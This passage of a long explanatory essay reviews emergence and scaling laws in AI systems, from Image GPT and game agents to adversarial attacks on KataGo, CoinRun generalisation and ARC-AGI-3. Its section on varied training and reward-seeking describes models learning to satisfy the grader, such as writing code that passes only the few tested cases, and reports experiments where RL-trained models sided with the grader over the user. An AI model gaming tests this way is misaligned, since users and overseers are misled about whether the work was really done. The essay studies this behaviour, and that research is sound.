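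More recent work looks for sudden changes inside the network. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp gains in the probability of the correct token, during training and between model sizes. Changing a handful of attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel, could bring out an ability before it would have appeared naturally. This suggests that the model lacked only one specific component. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also describes abrupt changes in continuous, internal measurements.

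Sudden changes of this kind are compatible with a smooth loss curve. According to one hypothesis, the quantization model, a network learns many separate skills, each abruptly but at different times. The loss averages over all of these skills, so it can fall smoothly without showing when the network learns any one of them.

### Emergence as a simpler description

Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, think this dispute is about the wrong property. In physics, a system has emergent properties if a new and much simpler description can predict its behaviour. For example, engineers can use quantities such as pressure and total mass to predict how water flows, without tracking each molecule. Emergence in this sense does not require a sudden change.

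They would therefore reserve the word for cases where a new ability comes with a new and simpler organisation inside the network. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- The new organisation appears as the system grows.
- The system changes rapidly, as water does when it freezes.
- The network compresses what it has learned and uses the compressed version.
- It discovers a small set of building blocks from which it can represent many things.
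- It can use what it learned from one task to solve another.

Their best-known example is a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, although nobody had shown it a board. Krakauer and colleagues consider even this evidence incomplete. Another study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network used the representation to predict moves.

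They also give an example of a sudden jump in performance without emergence. A computer program may fail completely until someone writes its last line and then work perfectly, even though nothing has reorganised itself.

Image GPT meets part of this standard. A linear probe can read an object's category from 1,536 numbers in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, so the network has compressed a picture into something simpler. But the probe doesn't establish that the model uses this information to predict pixels. The definition is also hard to apply because it requires understanding the network's internals well. Anyone trying to predict whether next year's model will be able to do a particular job still needs to know whether the ability could appear without warning.

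### What the four systems' results can show

To test for emergence in Wei and colleagues' sense, researchers need to train several versions of a model that differ in scale and little else. Most of the four projects didn't do this.

| System | Runs that can be compared | What they can show |
|---|---|---|
| Image GPT | Three model sizes with the same pictures and resolution | Whether features improve gradually with size |
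| BigGAN | Several batch sizes and layer widths | Whether image quality improves gradually with each |
| OpenAI Five | One long run, the later Rerun, and short tests of batch size | How skill grows during training |
| AlphaStar | One league, and short tests of separate ingredients | How skill grows during training, and what each ingredient adds |

Image GPT's accuracy rose with each increase in size, and BigGAN's scores improved with each increase in batch size. Neither shows a jump in ability, and the only sudden change in BigGAN's training was its collapse. Any threshold for object recognition in Image GPT was below 76 million parameters, the smallest size OpenAI tested.

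Neither game project trained full-scale agents of several sizes, so nobody knows whether a network a tenth as large would have played slightly worse or hopelessly. Berner and colleagues rated all versions of OpenAI Five under the final rules of the game, which put the older versions at a disadvantage because they had trained under different ones. The rating curve bends at around 600 petaflop/s-days, about when OpenAI gave the agent control of buyback and moved to a major new version of Dota 2. The researchers think this rating method contributed to the bend. A bend in a continuous measure can therefore have causes other than scale.

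### Scaling laws for images and video

Later and parallel studies trained many more models. Four months after Image GPT, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, another OpenAI paper, measured how the loss falls as transformers grow. They trained models to predict images, video, text with images, and answers to maths problems. In each case, the loss followed a power law plus a constant:

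L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here x is the model size or the amount of computation, and x₀, α and L∞ are constants fitted to the data. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model gets, because no model can predict every pixel of a photograph exactly. The second term is the reducible loss, which estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. DeepMind used the same measure to keep AlphaStar close to human play.

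For 32 by 32 images, the fitted law for a model with N parameters is

L(N) = 2.20 + (N/63)^(−0.13)

in nats per colour value, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. At a million parameters, this gives a loss of 2.48, and at a billion it gives 2.32. The total falls by only 7%, but the reducible part falls by 59%, from 0.28 to 0.12. For short videos, which the researchers first compressed into codes, the law is

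L(N) = 1.01 + (N/37,000)^(−0.24)

Because the exponent is larger, a tenfold increase in model size cuts reducible loss by 42% on these videos, compared with 26% on 32 by 32 images.

The laws also indicate how far off a perfect model is, though a model does not need to be perfect to recognise objects. They imply that getting within one nat of the irreducible loss for a whole 8 by 8 pixel picture would take about 1,900 petaflop/s-days, roughly half the compute used to train GPT-3. For a 32 by 32 pixel picture, the same target would take 2.7 × 10^26 petaflop/s-days, more than 10^19 times as much as the largest training runs of 2025.

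Henighan and colleagues tested recognition by fine-tuning their image models to classify ImageNet pictures. The classification loss also fell as a power law in model size, even for models whose loss at predicting pixels had almost levelled off. The last small improvements in prediction seem to contain a good deal of information about what the pictures show. This is good evidence that Image GPT's ability to recognise objects grew gradually with size.

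### Scaling laws for games

Loss is less useful in games, where the goal is to beat an opponent. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) used Elo ratings instead. They trained small versions of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games through self-play and searches ahead before each move. Their agents played Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players rotate parts of the board. They varied network size and the amount of training, and repeated each run six times. They then rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents.

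Ratings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of network size. To see what this means, give each player a strength γ, so that player i's expected score against player j is γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ). An Elo rating is 400 · log₁₀ γ. If the rating rises in a straight line with log N, then γ is proportional to N^α, and the expected score is

Eᵢ = 1 / (1 + (Nⱼ/Nᵢ)^α)

The exponent α was 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago, so an agent twice as large as its opponent has an expected score of about 65%. The same formula holds for training computation, with an exponent of 0.55 in both games, as long as each agent has the best network size for its amount of computation. Doubling the computation then gives an expected score of 59%, and ten times as much gives 78%. The trend continued until the agents played almost perfectly.

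Exponents can differ between games, or between kinds of network. Neumann and Gros calculate a compute exponent of about 1.3 from an earlier study of Hex, another board game, and can't explain the difference. They also found that the network's loss on positions with known solutions was a poor predictor of how well an agent would play, so in games a smooth trend in one measure doesn't guarantee a similar trend in another.

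Many reinforcement learning tasks have no opponent and therefore no Elo rating. The score may also be uneven, for instance if an agent earns nothing until it can clear a particular obstacle. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, dealt with this by replacing the score with "intrinsic performance", the smallest amount of computation with which any model in the family can reach that score. They found that it follows

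I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

where I is intrinsic performance, N is model size, E is the number of interactions with the environment, and the other symbols are fitted constants. One of their tasks was a one-against-one version of Dota 2.

The conversion removes sudden jumps in score almost by design. If a score doubles when computation rises by 1%, intrinsic performance rises by only about 1%. The law therefore helps researchers choose a model size, but they still need to know how the score depends on computation to predict an agent's actual score.

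### New behaviour in networks with up to 1,024 layers

*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest recent case of apparent jumps in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained simulated robots, including an arm, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, to reach a given goal without human examples or rewards for partial progress. Networks for this kind of task usually have two to five layers, but the researchers used 4 to 64, and up to 1,024 on the hardest tasks.

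They used contrastive reinforcement learning. One network, the critic, turns a situation and an action into a list of numbers, and turns a possible goal into another. It learns to tell goals that the robot went on to reach from goals taken from other attempts. A second network, the actor, learns to choose actions that the critic associates with the current goal. These are some of the results, measured as the number of time steps out of 1,000 that the robot spent near its goal:

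| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, easy pushing task | 308 | 762 |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |

Performance often jumped at a particular network depth, such as 8 layers for the ant in the big maze and 64 for the humanoid in the U-shaped maze. Behaviour also changed with depth. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked upright. In the U-shaped maze, the humanoid still tended to collapse at the wall with 64 layers, but learned to vault over it with 256.

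Schaeffer and colleagues' objection applies to the scores. A robot that stops just short of the goal area gets no credit, and the researchers mostly doubled the depth each time, so a steep but continuous rise could look like a jump. Plotting the robot's final distance from the goal would be a fairer test. The change in behaviour is harder to explain this way, because walking differs from falling in kind, not just in degree. Even so, there may have been intermediate stages at depths nobody tried.

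To find out why depth helped, the researchers let one network collect experience while a deep and a shallow network both learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. Deep networks were therefore better at learning from good data and necessary for finding it. This feedback could make progress look sudden, because a robot that starts to reach new places also gets better data to learn from.

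Larger batches, which had made little difference with 4 layers, also became useful in deeper networks. Doubling the depth from 4 to 8 layers helped more than making each layer eight times wider, even though the extra width adds far more parameters.

But depth helped only under certain conditions. The networks needed three existing techniques that make deep networks easier to train, and other common reinforcement learning algorithms improved little or not at all with more than 4 layers. When the robots learned from a fixed collection of recordings instead of their own experience, going from 4 to 64 layers made performance much worse in two of three environments. Training in the U-shaped maze also took 134 hours with 1,024 layers, compared with about 3 hours with 4.

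### Reinforcement learning for language models

Developers now also use a great deal of reinforcement learning to train language models, for example by rewarding correct answers to maths problems. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to study how the results depend on computation. They fitted the share of problems solved with an S-shaped curve:

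R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the share solved at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Neumann and Gros's formula for the expected score in a game has the same form. If B is 1, increasing the computation from a tenth of C_mid to ten times C_mid takes the model from 9% to 91% of the possible gain along a continuous curve.

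The researchers were able to forecast the result of a 100,000 GPU-hour training run from its early part. They also found that some choices in the training method changed the score at which the model levelled off, while others mainly changed how quickly it approached that score. A method that looks better in a short run may therefore be worse in a long one. The forecasts cover the average score on problems like those used in training, so they don't indicate which new kinds of problem a model will learn to solve.

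### What researchers can forecast

Researchers can forecast loss fairly well, and some average scores too. For example, Yan and colleagues' prediction of a pixel model's accuracy on ImageNet was off by only 0.02 percentage points after a fivefold increase in computation. Ratings in board games are also predictable if the training method stays the same. OpenAI's Rerun, which had a better training setup than the original OpenAI Five, used about a fifth of the computation. If Dota 2 followed the same law as Connect Four, Rerun would be expected to win about 29% of games against the original, but it won over 98% because of the better setup.

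Particular abilities are harder to forecast, even if the underlying progress is smooth. On a task with 50 steps, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes the task in 22% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in 61%. A forecast of per-step accuracy that is off by two points would usually count as excellent, but here that error would greatly change the predicted completion rate.

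Prediction is harder still if the ability depends on something that the network learns all at once. Before Du and colleagues' models reached the threshold, researchers could not have told from their MMLU scores that they were about to improve. Wang and colleagues found critical depths that varied from task to task, and had no formula for predicting them. Once one model has crossed a threshold, its loss at that point is a reasonable guide for other models trained on the same data, but researchers have no such guide for an ability that no model has yet shown.

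## How far learned skill reaches beyond its training conditions

A rating predicts an agent's results only when its opponents and tasks resemble those used to calculate it. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar each lost some public games to unusual play, but people had at most a few days to look for weaknesses. Anyone can download a superhuman program for the board game Go and train against it for as long as they like. Researchers who did this found that an agent much better than any human can still lose to an opponent that amateurs beat easily.

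### How a weak player beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned by playing against itself. One part of its neural network suggests moves and another estimates the chance of winning. KataGo uses both to search possible continuations before each move.

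In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program with the sole aim of beating the Go program KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its parameters. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

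The adversary started with random parameters, so it would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo. The researchers therefore trained it first against early versions that KataGo's developer had published, and moved on to a stronger version whenever the adversary won often enough. Later they also let KataGo search more positions per move.

Their first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo would pass when it seemed to be far ahead, but under the computer scoring rules it had trained with, a few stray enemy stones stopped it from counting the territory around them. The adversary trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers easily fixed the weakness by adding a rule against premature passing, after which the adversary lost all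 1,000 test games.

They then repeated the training against the repaired program and produced a more serious attack, in which the new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and the program often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Training this "cyclic" adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and over a hundred times as much as training the first adversary. That is more than it takes to train a superhuman player, since an early version of KataGo beat the superhuman program ELF OpenGo after using less than a quarter as much computation as the cyclic adversary.

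Search helped KataGo only a little against the cyclic adversary. The adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo didn't search, and 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo searched a million positions per move, and 72% when it searched ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. One likely reason search doesn't solve the problem is that KataGo uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches.

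The adversary beats KataGo at Go but loses to human amateurs, who in turn lose to KataGo. Some researchers had expected such cycles to become rare among very strong players.

### Why people could copy the attack

The adversary's strategy was a general plan rather than an exact sequence of moves, so a person could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied records of the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat virtually anyone.

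Other people have used the same plan against several other strong Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The adversary program did much worse against these two, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, because it still predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. The shared weakness suggests that its cause is something these programs have in common. Wang and colleagues also cite Timbers and colleagues, who separately beat a copy of AlphaZero in 65% of games when it searched 800 positions per move.

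### Attempts to defend Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began running a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games with a slightly different version of the same attack when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

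Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In one, they repeated a two-step process for nine rounds, training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and then training the adversary to beat the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, so that it would stay good at normal Go.

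| Version of KataGo | Type of attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Official, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Official, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

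The gift attack was new. In it, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones because it predicts that it can capture one in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids that move. KataGo had trained with this rule, and one of its inputs marks the moves the rule forbids.

After the arms race, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries but not the last one, or a new one trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computation. The new attacks differed from the old ones in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People barely notice these differences, which don't make the attack any harder for them to stop. KataGo had apparently learned to defend against particular versions of the attack without learning the general idea behind it.

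The third defence was to change the architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, whose small filters might have trouble with a ring that stretches across the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-strength Go program with a transformer instead, but cyclic attacks beat that too. Because this result ruled out convolution as the cause, they consider self-play a likely explanation.

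The defences did increase the compute needed for attacks, though. The gift attack on the December 2023 version worked less well when KataGo searched more, as did the new adversary's attack after the arms race. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make exploiting KataGo require too much compute to be practical, but nobody has demonstrated this.

### What this means for self-play, Dota and StarCraft

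An agent trained by self-play learns mostly about situations that its own style of play produces, although in theory idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. If neither copy of a Go agent tries to surround a ring of stones, neither learns that the ring is in danger. More games between the two copies may then raise their average strength without exposing the mistake. The Go results show that such a mistake can remain even after enough training to surpass every human.

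Later work on smaller games also found agents to be fragile. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removed some of a trained agent's legal actions. In one family of poker games, the adversary's removals did 2.2 times as much damage as random ones when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. The weakness appeared with five learning algorithms, and further training didn't fix it. Removing a player's options differs from outplaying it, so this only indirectly supports the findings in Go.

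*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a program that searches for varied situations in which an agent makes mistakes. This takes fewer resources than training an opponent to find weak spots, because it needs no further training, and it works with any type of agent.

We can't tell from these results how easy OpenAI Five or AlphaStar would have been to exploit. Neither lab released its final agent, so outsiders could not train against it. AlphaStar may have been harder to exploit than the Go agents, because its training included exploiters, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a league of this kind may be more robust than self-play. But the nine-round arms race in Go also used opponents that existed only to find weaknesses, and that wasn't enough to prevent exploitation. Search made KataGo somewhat harder to beat, and neither OpenAI Five nor AlphaStar searched ahead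 before acting. A patient attacker would probably have found a weakness in them, but we can't infer a win rate from Go.

### CoinRun and Procgen: how many levels are enough?

An agent can also fail because the game has changed. Reinforcement learning researchers used to test most agents on the levels they had trained on, but such tests can't distinguish a skilled player from one that has memorised the route. To address this, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built CoinRun for their 2018 paper *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. CoinRun is a simple platform game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited.

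The researchers trained eight agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and then tested them on new ones. They also trained a ninth agent that never saw the same level twice. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps, or roughly two million games, so the agent with 100 levels played each of them about 20,000 times.

Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. All the agents trained for equally long, so the difference came from the variety of the levels. A deeper network narrowed the gap, as did standard methods for reducing memorisation, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training.

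A year later, Cobbe and colleagues extended the experiment to Procgen, a collection of 16 games. In almost all of them, agents trained on few levels did well on those levels but poorly on new ones. In some games, an agent needed as many as 10,000 training levels before it did about as well on new levels as on old ones. Larger networks also learned faster and generalised better.

Beyond a certain number of training levels, adding more also improved many agents' performance on the levels they trained on, even though a larger set is harder to memorise. The researchers suggest that a varied set includes easier levels, where an agent can learn skills that it then uses on harder ones.

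But training on more levels doesn't prepare an agent for changes in something that is the same in all of them. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far end of the level, so training rewarded going to the end just as much as going to the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues later moved the coin elsewhere and found that trained agents often ran past it to the end. The agents could still jump over obstacles in levels they had never seen, but they had learned to reach the end of the level instead of the coin.

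### From new levels to new tasks

In 2021, DeepMind extended this idea from levels to whole tasks with XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world. A program varied the landscape, objects, other players and goals, which ranged from standing near a purple cube to playing a version of hide-and-seek. It also chose training tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at the time.

DeepMind reported that each agent in the last generation had trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million unique tasks. The agents made at least some progress on every generated test task except a few that even people couldn't do. When an agent had no ready solution, it often experimented, moving objects around until it reached the goal. This was good evidence that varied training can produce useful general habits. But the test tasks used the same kind of world, controls and types of object as training,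 so the agents were not ready for an ordinary video game.

XLand's agents mostly learned during training. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), another DeepMind team trained an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent) to learn while being tested. AdA plays the same unfamiliar task several times. The task has hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch, so AdA has to experiment and remember the result for the next attempt.

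AdA's parameters don't change while it adapts to a new task. A transformer stores its recent experience and uses it to choose the next action, much as GPT-3 picks up a task from examples in its prompt. In training, reinforcement learning rewarded AdA across many tasks for doing well after a few attempts, so it learned how to explore rather than how to solve any one task. On a set of hand-designed tasks, it improved within minutes, about as quickly as human players.

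AdA adapted better as the researchers enlarged its transformer from 6 million to 265 million parameters and gave it a longer memory. It also improved when they drew the training tasks from a pool of 25 billion instead of 200 million, and when they chose tasks at the edge of its ability. This is evidence that scale helps, but they had to increase the variety of tasks along with the size of the model, and they needed a good method for choosing which tasks to train on.

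SIMA 2, which DeepMind presented in November 2025, follows instructions in ordinary language to act in commercial video games. It sees the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse. DeepMind built it on Gemini, a language-and-vision model, and trained it partly on recordings of people playing. It could follow instructions in games it had not trained on, including the Viking survival game *ASKA*, and did much better in them than the first SIMA. DeepMind said it still had trouble with long tasks, precise control and remembering earlier events.

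AdA learned entirely from generated tasks, with no prior knowledge of the world. SIMA 2 instead starts from a model that has already learned from its pre-training data what an axe or a campfire is for, and game training teaches it to act on that knowledge. Its success in a new game is therefore partly due to pre-training, and the published results don't fully separate the effects of pre-training and game training.

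Developers now train general models in varied environments on a much larger scale. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that reinforcement learning for AI agents spans about a million environments, and that reinforcement learning now generally uses more computation than pre-training. Most of these environments are presumably not games.

A large set of environments can still lack variety, as CoinRun's coin illustrates. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) argues that developers should choose environments by the abilities a model needs to solve them. Earlier methods compared descriptions of the environments, but tasks with different descriptions can require the same skill.

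### General models in games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026, is probably the most direct test of how well a model copes with an unfamiliar game. It consists of turn-based puzzle games on a two-dimensional grid. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, calibrated the difficulty with human players, who can solve all the games.

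Models did poorly on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark at first, partly because of how researchers ran the tests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment with two settings on its model GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The other, called compaction, condensed a long history so that the model could continue. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got beyond the first.

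ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports results for a newer model with and without its stored reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when it also kept its reasoning. Without the stored reasoning, raising the model's effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%, still below the 98% it exceeded at all of those settings with the reasoning kept.

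GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that the model wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. When the model had only its notes, raising effort from medium to maximum cut the cost of the test from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model needed fewer moves.

Hamza Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that by December, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with its reasoning kept between moves. Tufa Labs won a separate competition for open-source systems that can run without an internet connection, with a score of 72.56%. So open-source systems also have this ability, although the largest commercial models are well ahead.

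These results are much stronger evidence of general competence than a win at Dota 2, because the model has to learn each game as it plays. But ARC Prize publishes some of the games, so developers can train models on similar ones, and the tests may measure how well a model handles new games of a familiar kind. The games also pause until the player moves. GPT-6 Astra failed most of its tasks in League of Legends, which runs in real time, even though the model had written instructions and there is plenty of advice about the game online.

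Better-known games are a weaker test of how a model handles unfamiliar problems. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed, but the internet has many guides to that game, so the model may have combined remembered facts with skills learned elsewhere. This is useful, and people do it too, but it requires less discovery than solving a puzzle whose rules nobody has described.

### Varied training and reward-seeking

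Varied training can lead a model to learn different general strategies. The model might learn to plan carefully and check its work, since these help on almost every task. It might also learn to predict what the grader will reward and then do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. For instance, a model writing a program might detect that the automatic tests cover only a few cases and write code that handles only those.

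Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. One prediction is that at fixed computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, which can include reward-seeking.

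A simpler model in *Physics of RL*, an earlier post, helps explain why. It builds on the idea in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that training makes a way of thinking more common if it tends to come before high reward. Suppose a model reasons about the grader in a share p of its attempts. Let r₁ be its average reward when it does so and r₀ its average reward when it doesn't. A standard equation from evolutionary biology, which the post's model resembles, then gives the rate of change:

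dp/dt = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

If reasoning about the grader earns more reward, the share of attempts that do it, p, rises. With a constant advantage of 0.1, p takes about 46 units of training time to go from 1% to 50%. Starting from one in a million takes about 138 units, only three times as long, so even a very rare habit can become dominant if its advantage lasts.

The advantage often won't last, because the model also gets better at each task directly. Once it has learned to solve a task without thinking about the grader, r₀ catches up with r₁ and the habit stops spreading. The outcome depends on whether the habit spreads before r₀ catches up.

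Variety affects this race because some skills transfer better than others. Suppose a million attempts are divided equally among the environments. Suppose also that a trick that works in one environment is useless in the others, while practice at reward-seeking in one environment helps a tenth as much in each of the others.

| Number of environments | Practice at each local trick | Effective practice at reward-seeking in each environment |
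|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 attempts | 190,000 attempts |
| 1,000 | 1,000 attempts | 100,900 attempts |

Increasing the number of training environments from 10 to 1,000 cuts practice at each local trick by 99%, but cuts effective practice at the general habit of reward-seeking by less than half. The general habit therefore goes from getting about twice as much practice as each local trick to getting about a hundred times as much. In simulations for *Physics of RL*, habits that were rarer at the start needed more varied training to take over, and the relationship was close to a straight line on log-log axes.

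The post's argument depends on the assumption that reward-seeking transfers better than the skills it competes with. That is plausible for tricks such as memorising a route through one level, but it isn't obvious for broader skills. One commenter gives the example of arithmetic, which transfers well and has nothing to do with reward. Another points out that thinking about rewards takes effort, so training may not favour it if the model could use that effort to improve at the task itself. The post also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a reward-seeking model do the same task, an assumption its author considers unrealistic.

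Reward-seeking does not always lead to bad behaviour. If the grader rewards exactly what users want, a reward-seeking model will also serve its users. The danger comes when the grader rewards something else, or when the model treats a task as ungraded.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 that their grader wanted one thing and some other authority, such as the user, wanted another. Versions that had been through more reinforcement learning sided with the grader more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so this doesn't refute the first result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

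Both experiments compared different amounts of reinforcement learning. A direct test of the prediction would keep computation fixed and change only the number of environments, as Cobbe and colleagues did with the levels of CoinRun. *Physics of RL* proposes a similar test with small language models. Researchers could first measure how much reward-seeking helps in each environment and how well it transfers to the others.

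## Arguments for and against scale as a sufficient cause

Nobody argues that a larger network would become generally intelligent just by playing more Dota 2. The strong scaling hypothesis also requires enough varied data, and each of the four systems trained on a single game or on still pictures. Their results can support it only as part of a longer argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. Systems with fairly simple learning methods improved when developers gave them more computation, data or parameters.
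2. Some of them gained useful abilities that the training objective had not asked for.
3. This happens because, on a large and varied problem, a general solution lowers the error more cheaply than a collection of shortcuts.
4. Predicting human text, or doing well at a very wide range of tasks, is varied enough to require general intelligence.
5. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so developers will be able to afford networks large enough to find that general solution.
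6. Training ever larger networks on enough varied data will therefore produce general intelligence, without further major inventions.

The four systems provide evidence about improvement with scale and about abilities that arise as by-products of training. The claims about general solutions and human text come mainly from Branwen. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for relying on cheaper computation.

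### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. Researchers usually plan as if the amount of computation were fixed, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But within a few years they have far more computation, and the hand-built knowledge starts to hinder further progress.

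The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded with search and self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that searched for edges and other hand-picked features.

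This history supports a weaker claim than the strong scaling hypothesis, and a supporter of the weak scaling hypothesis could accept all of Sutton's essay. Sutton argues that search and learning win in the long run, not that the existing methods are sufficient. Both are broad families, and people had to invent the methods within them that succeeded. He notes that modern vision networks still have convolution built in. He also wants researchers to build in "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity", which someone has to invent.

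### Branwen's mechanism: when shortcuts stop paying

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen tries to explain why large networks would find general solutions. Branwen argues that a large network contains a vast number of smaller sub-models that could each fit the data. Those that memorise examples or rely on superficial features are the quickest to learn, hence Branwen's phrase "neural nets are lazy". If the problem is small or repetitive, the network can still be relying on these sub-models when training ends.

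Arithmetic shows how a network could shift from memorising answers to learning a general method. Branwen guesses that a network could memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up. There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers below 100, so memorising them all would take no more space than learning to add. For numbers below 1,000 there are a million sums, and for numbers below 10,000 there are 100 million. With that many sums to predict, the general method would take far less space than memorising.

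The same reasoning applies to learning itself. If the data contain thousands of slightly different tasks, learning how to pick up a new task may be more efficient than storing a method for each. Matthew Botvinick's team at DeepMind had found this kind of learning in systems with a memory that were trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks, and Branwen quotes him as saying, "You can't stop it." The CoinRun agents also fit the account, since they memorised small sets of levels but learned to play new ones after training on thousands.

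Human text is supposed to be the most demanding problem of this kind. People rely on logic and cause and effect when they write, usually without spelling them out. A model that has mastered grammar will still make mistakes such as predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer, or forgetting that a character has died. To predict text as well as a person does, it would have to stop making these mistakes.

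Branwen used OpenAI's formula for the loss of the GPT-3 models to estimate how much further scaling could go:

L(C) = 2.57 · C^(−0.048)

With C in petaflop/s-days, GPT-3's value of 3,640 gives a predicted loss of 1.73. A thousand times as much computation gives 1.24, which is 28% lower. Branwen thought GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but that compares a figure in bits with one in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the drop was only about 25%. The correction strengthens Branwen's case, because it means that OpenAI had already gone from GPT-2 to GPT-3's in-context learning with a drop of roughly the predicted size. The comparison is rough, though, because the two models were trained on different text.

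### Branwen's own doubts
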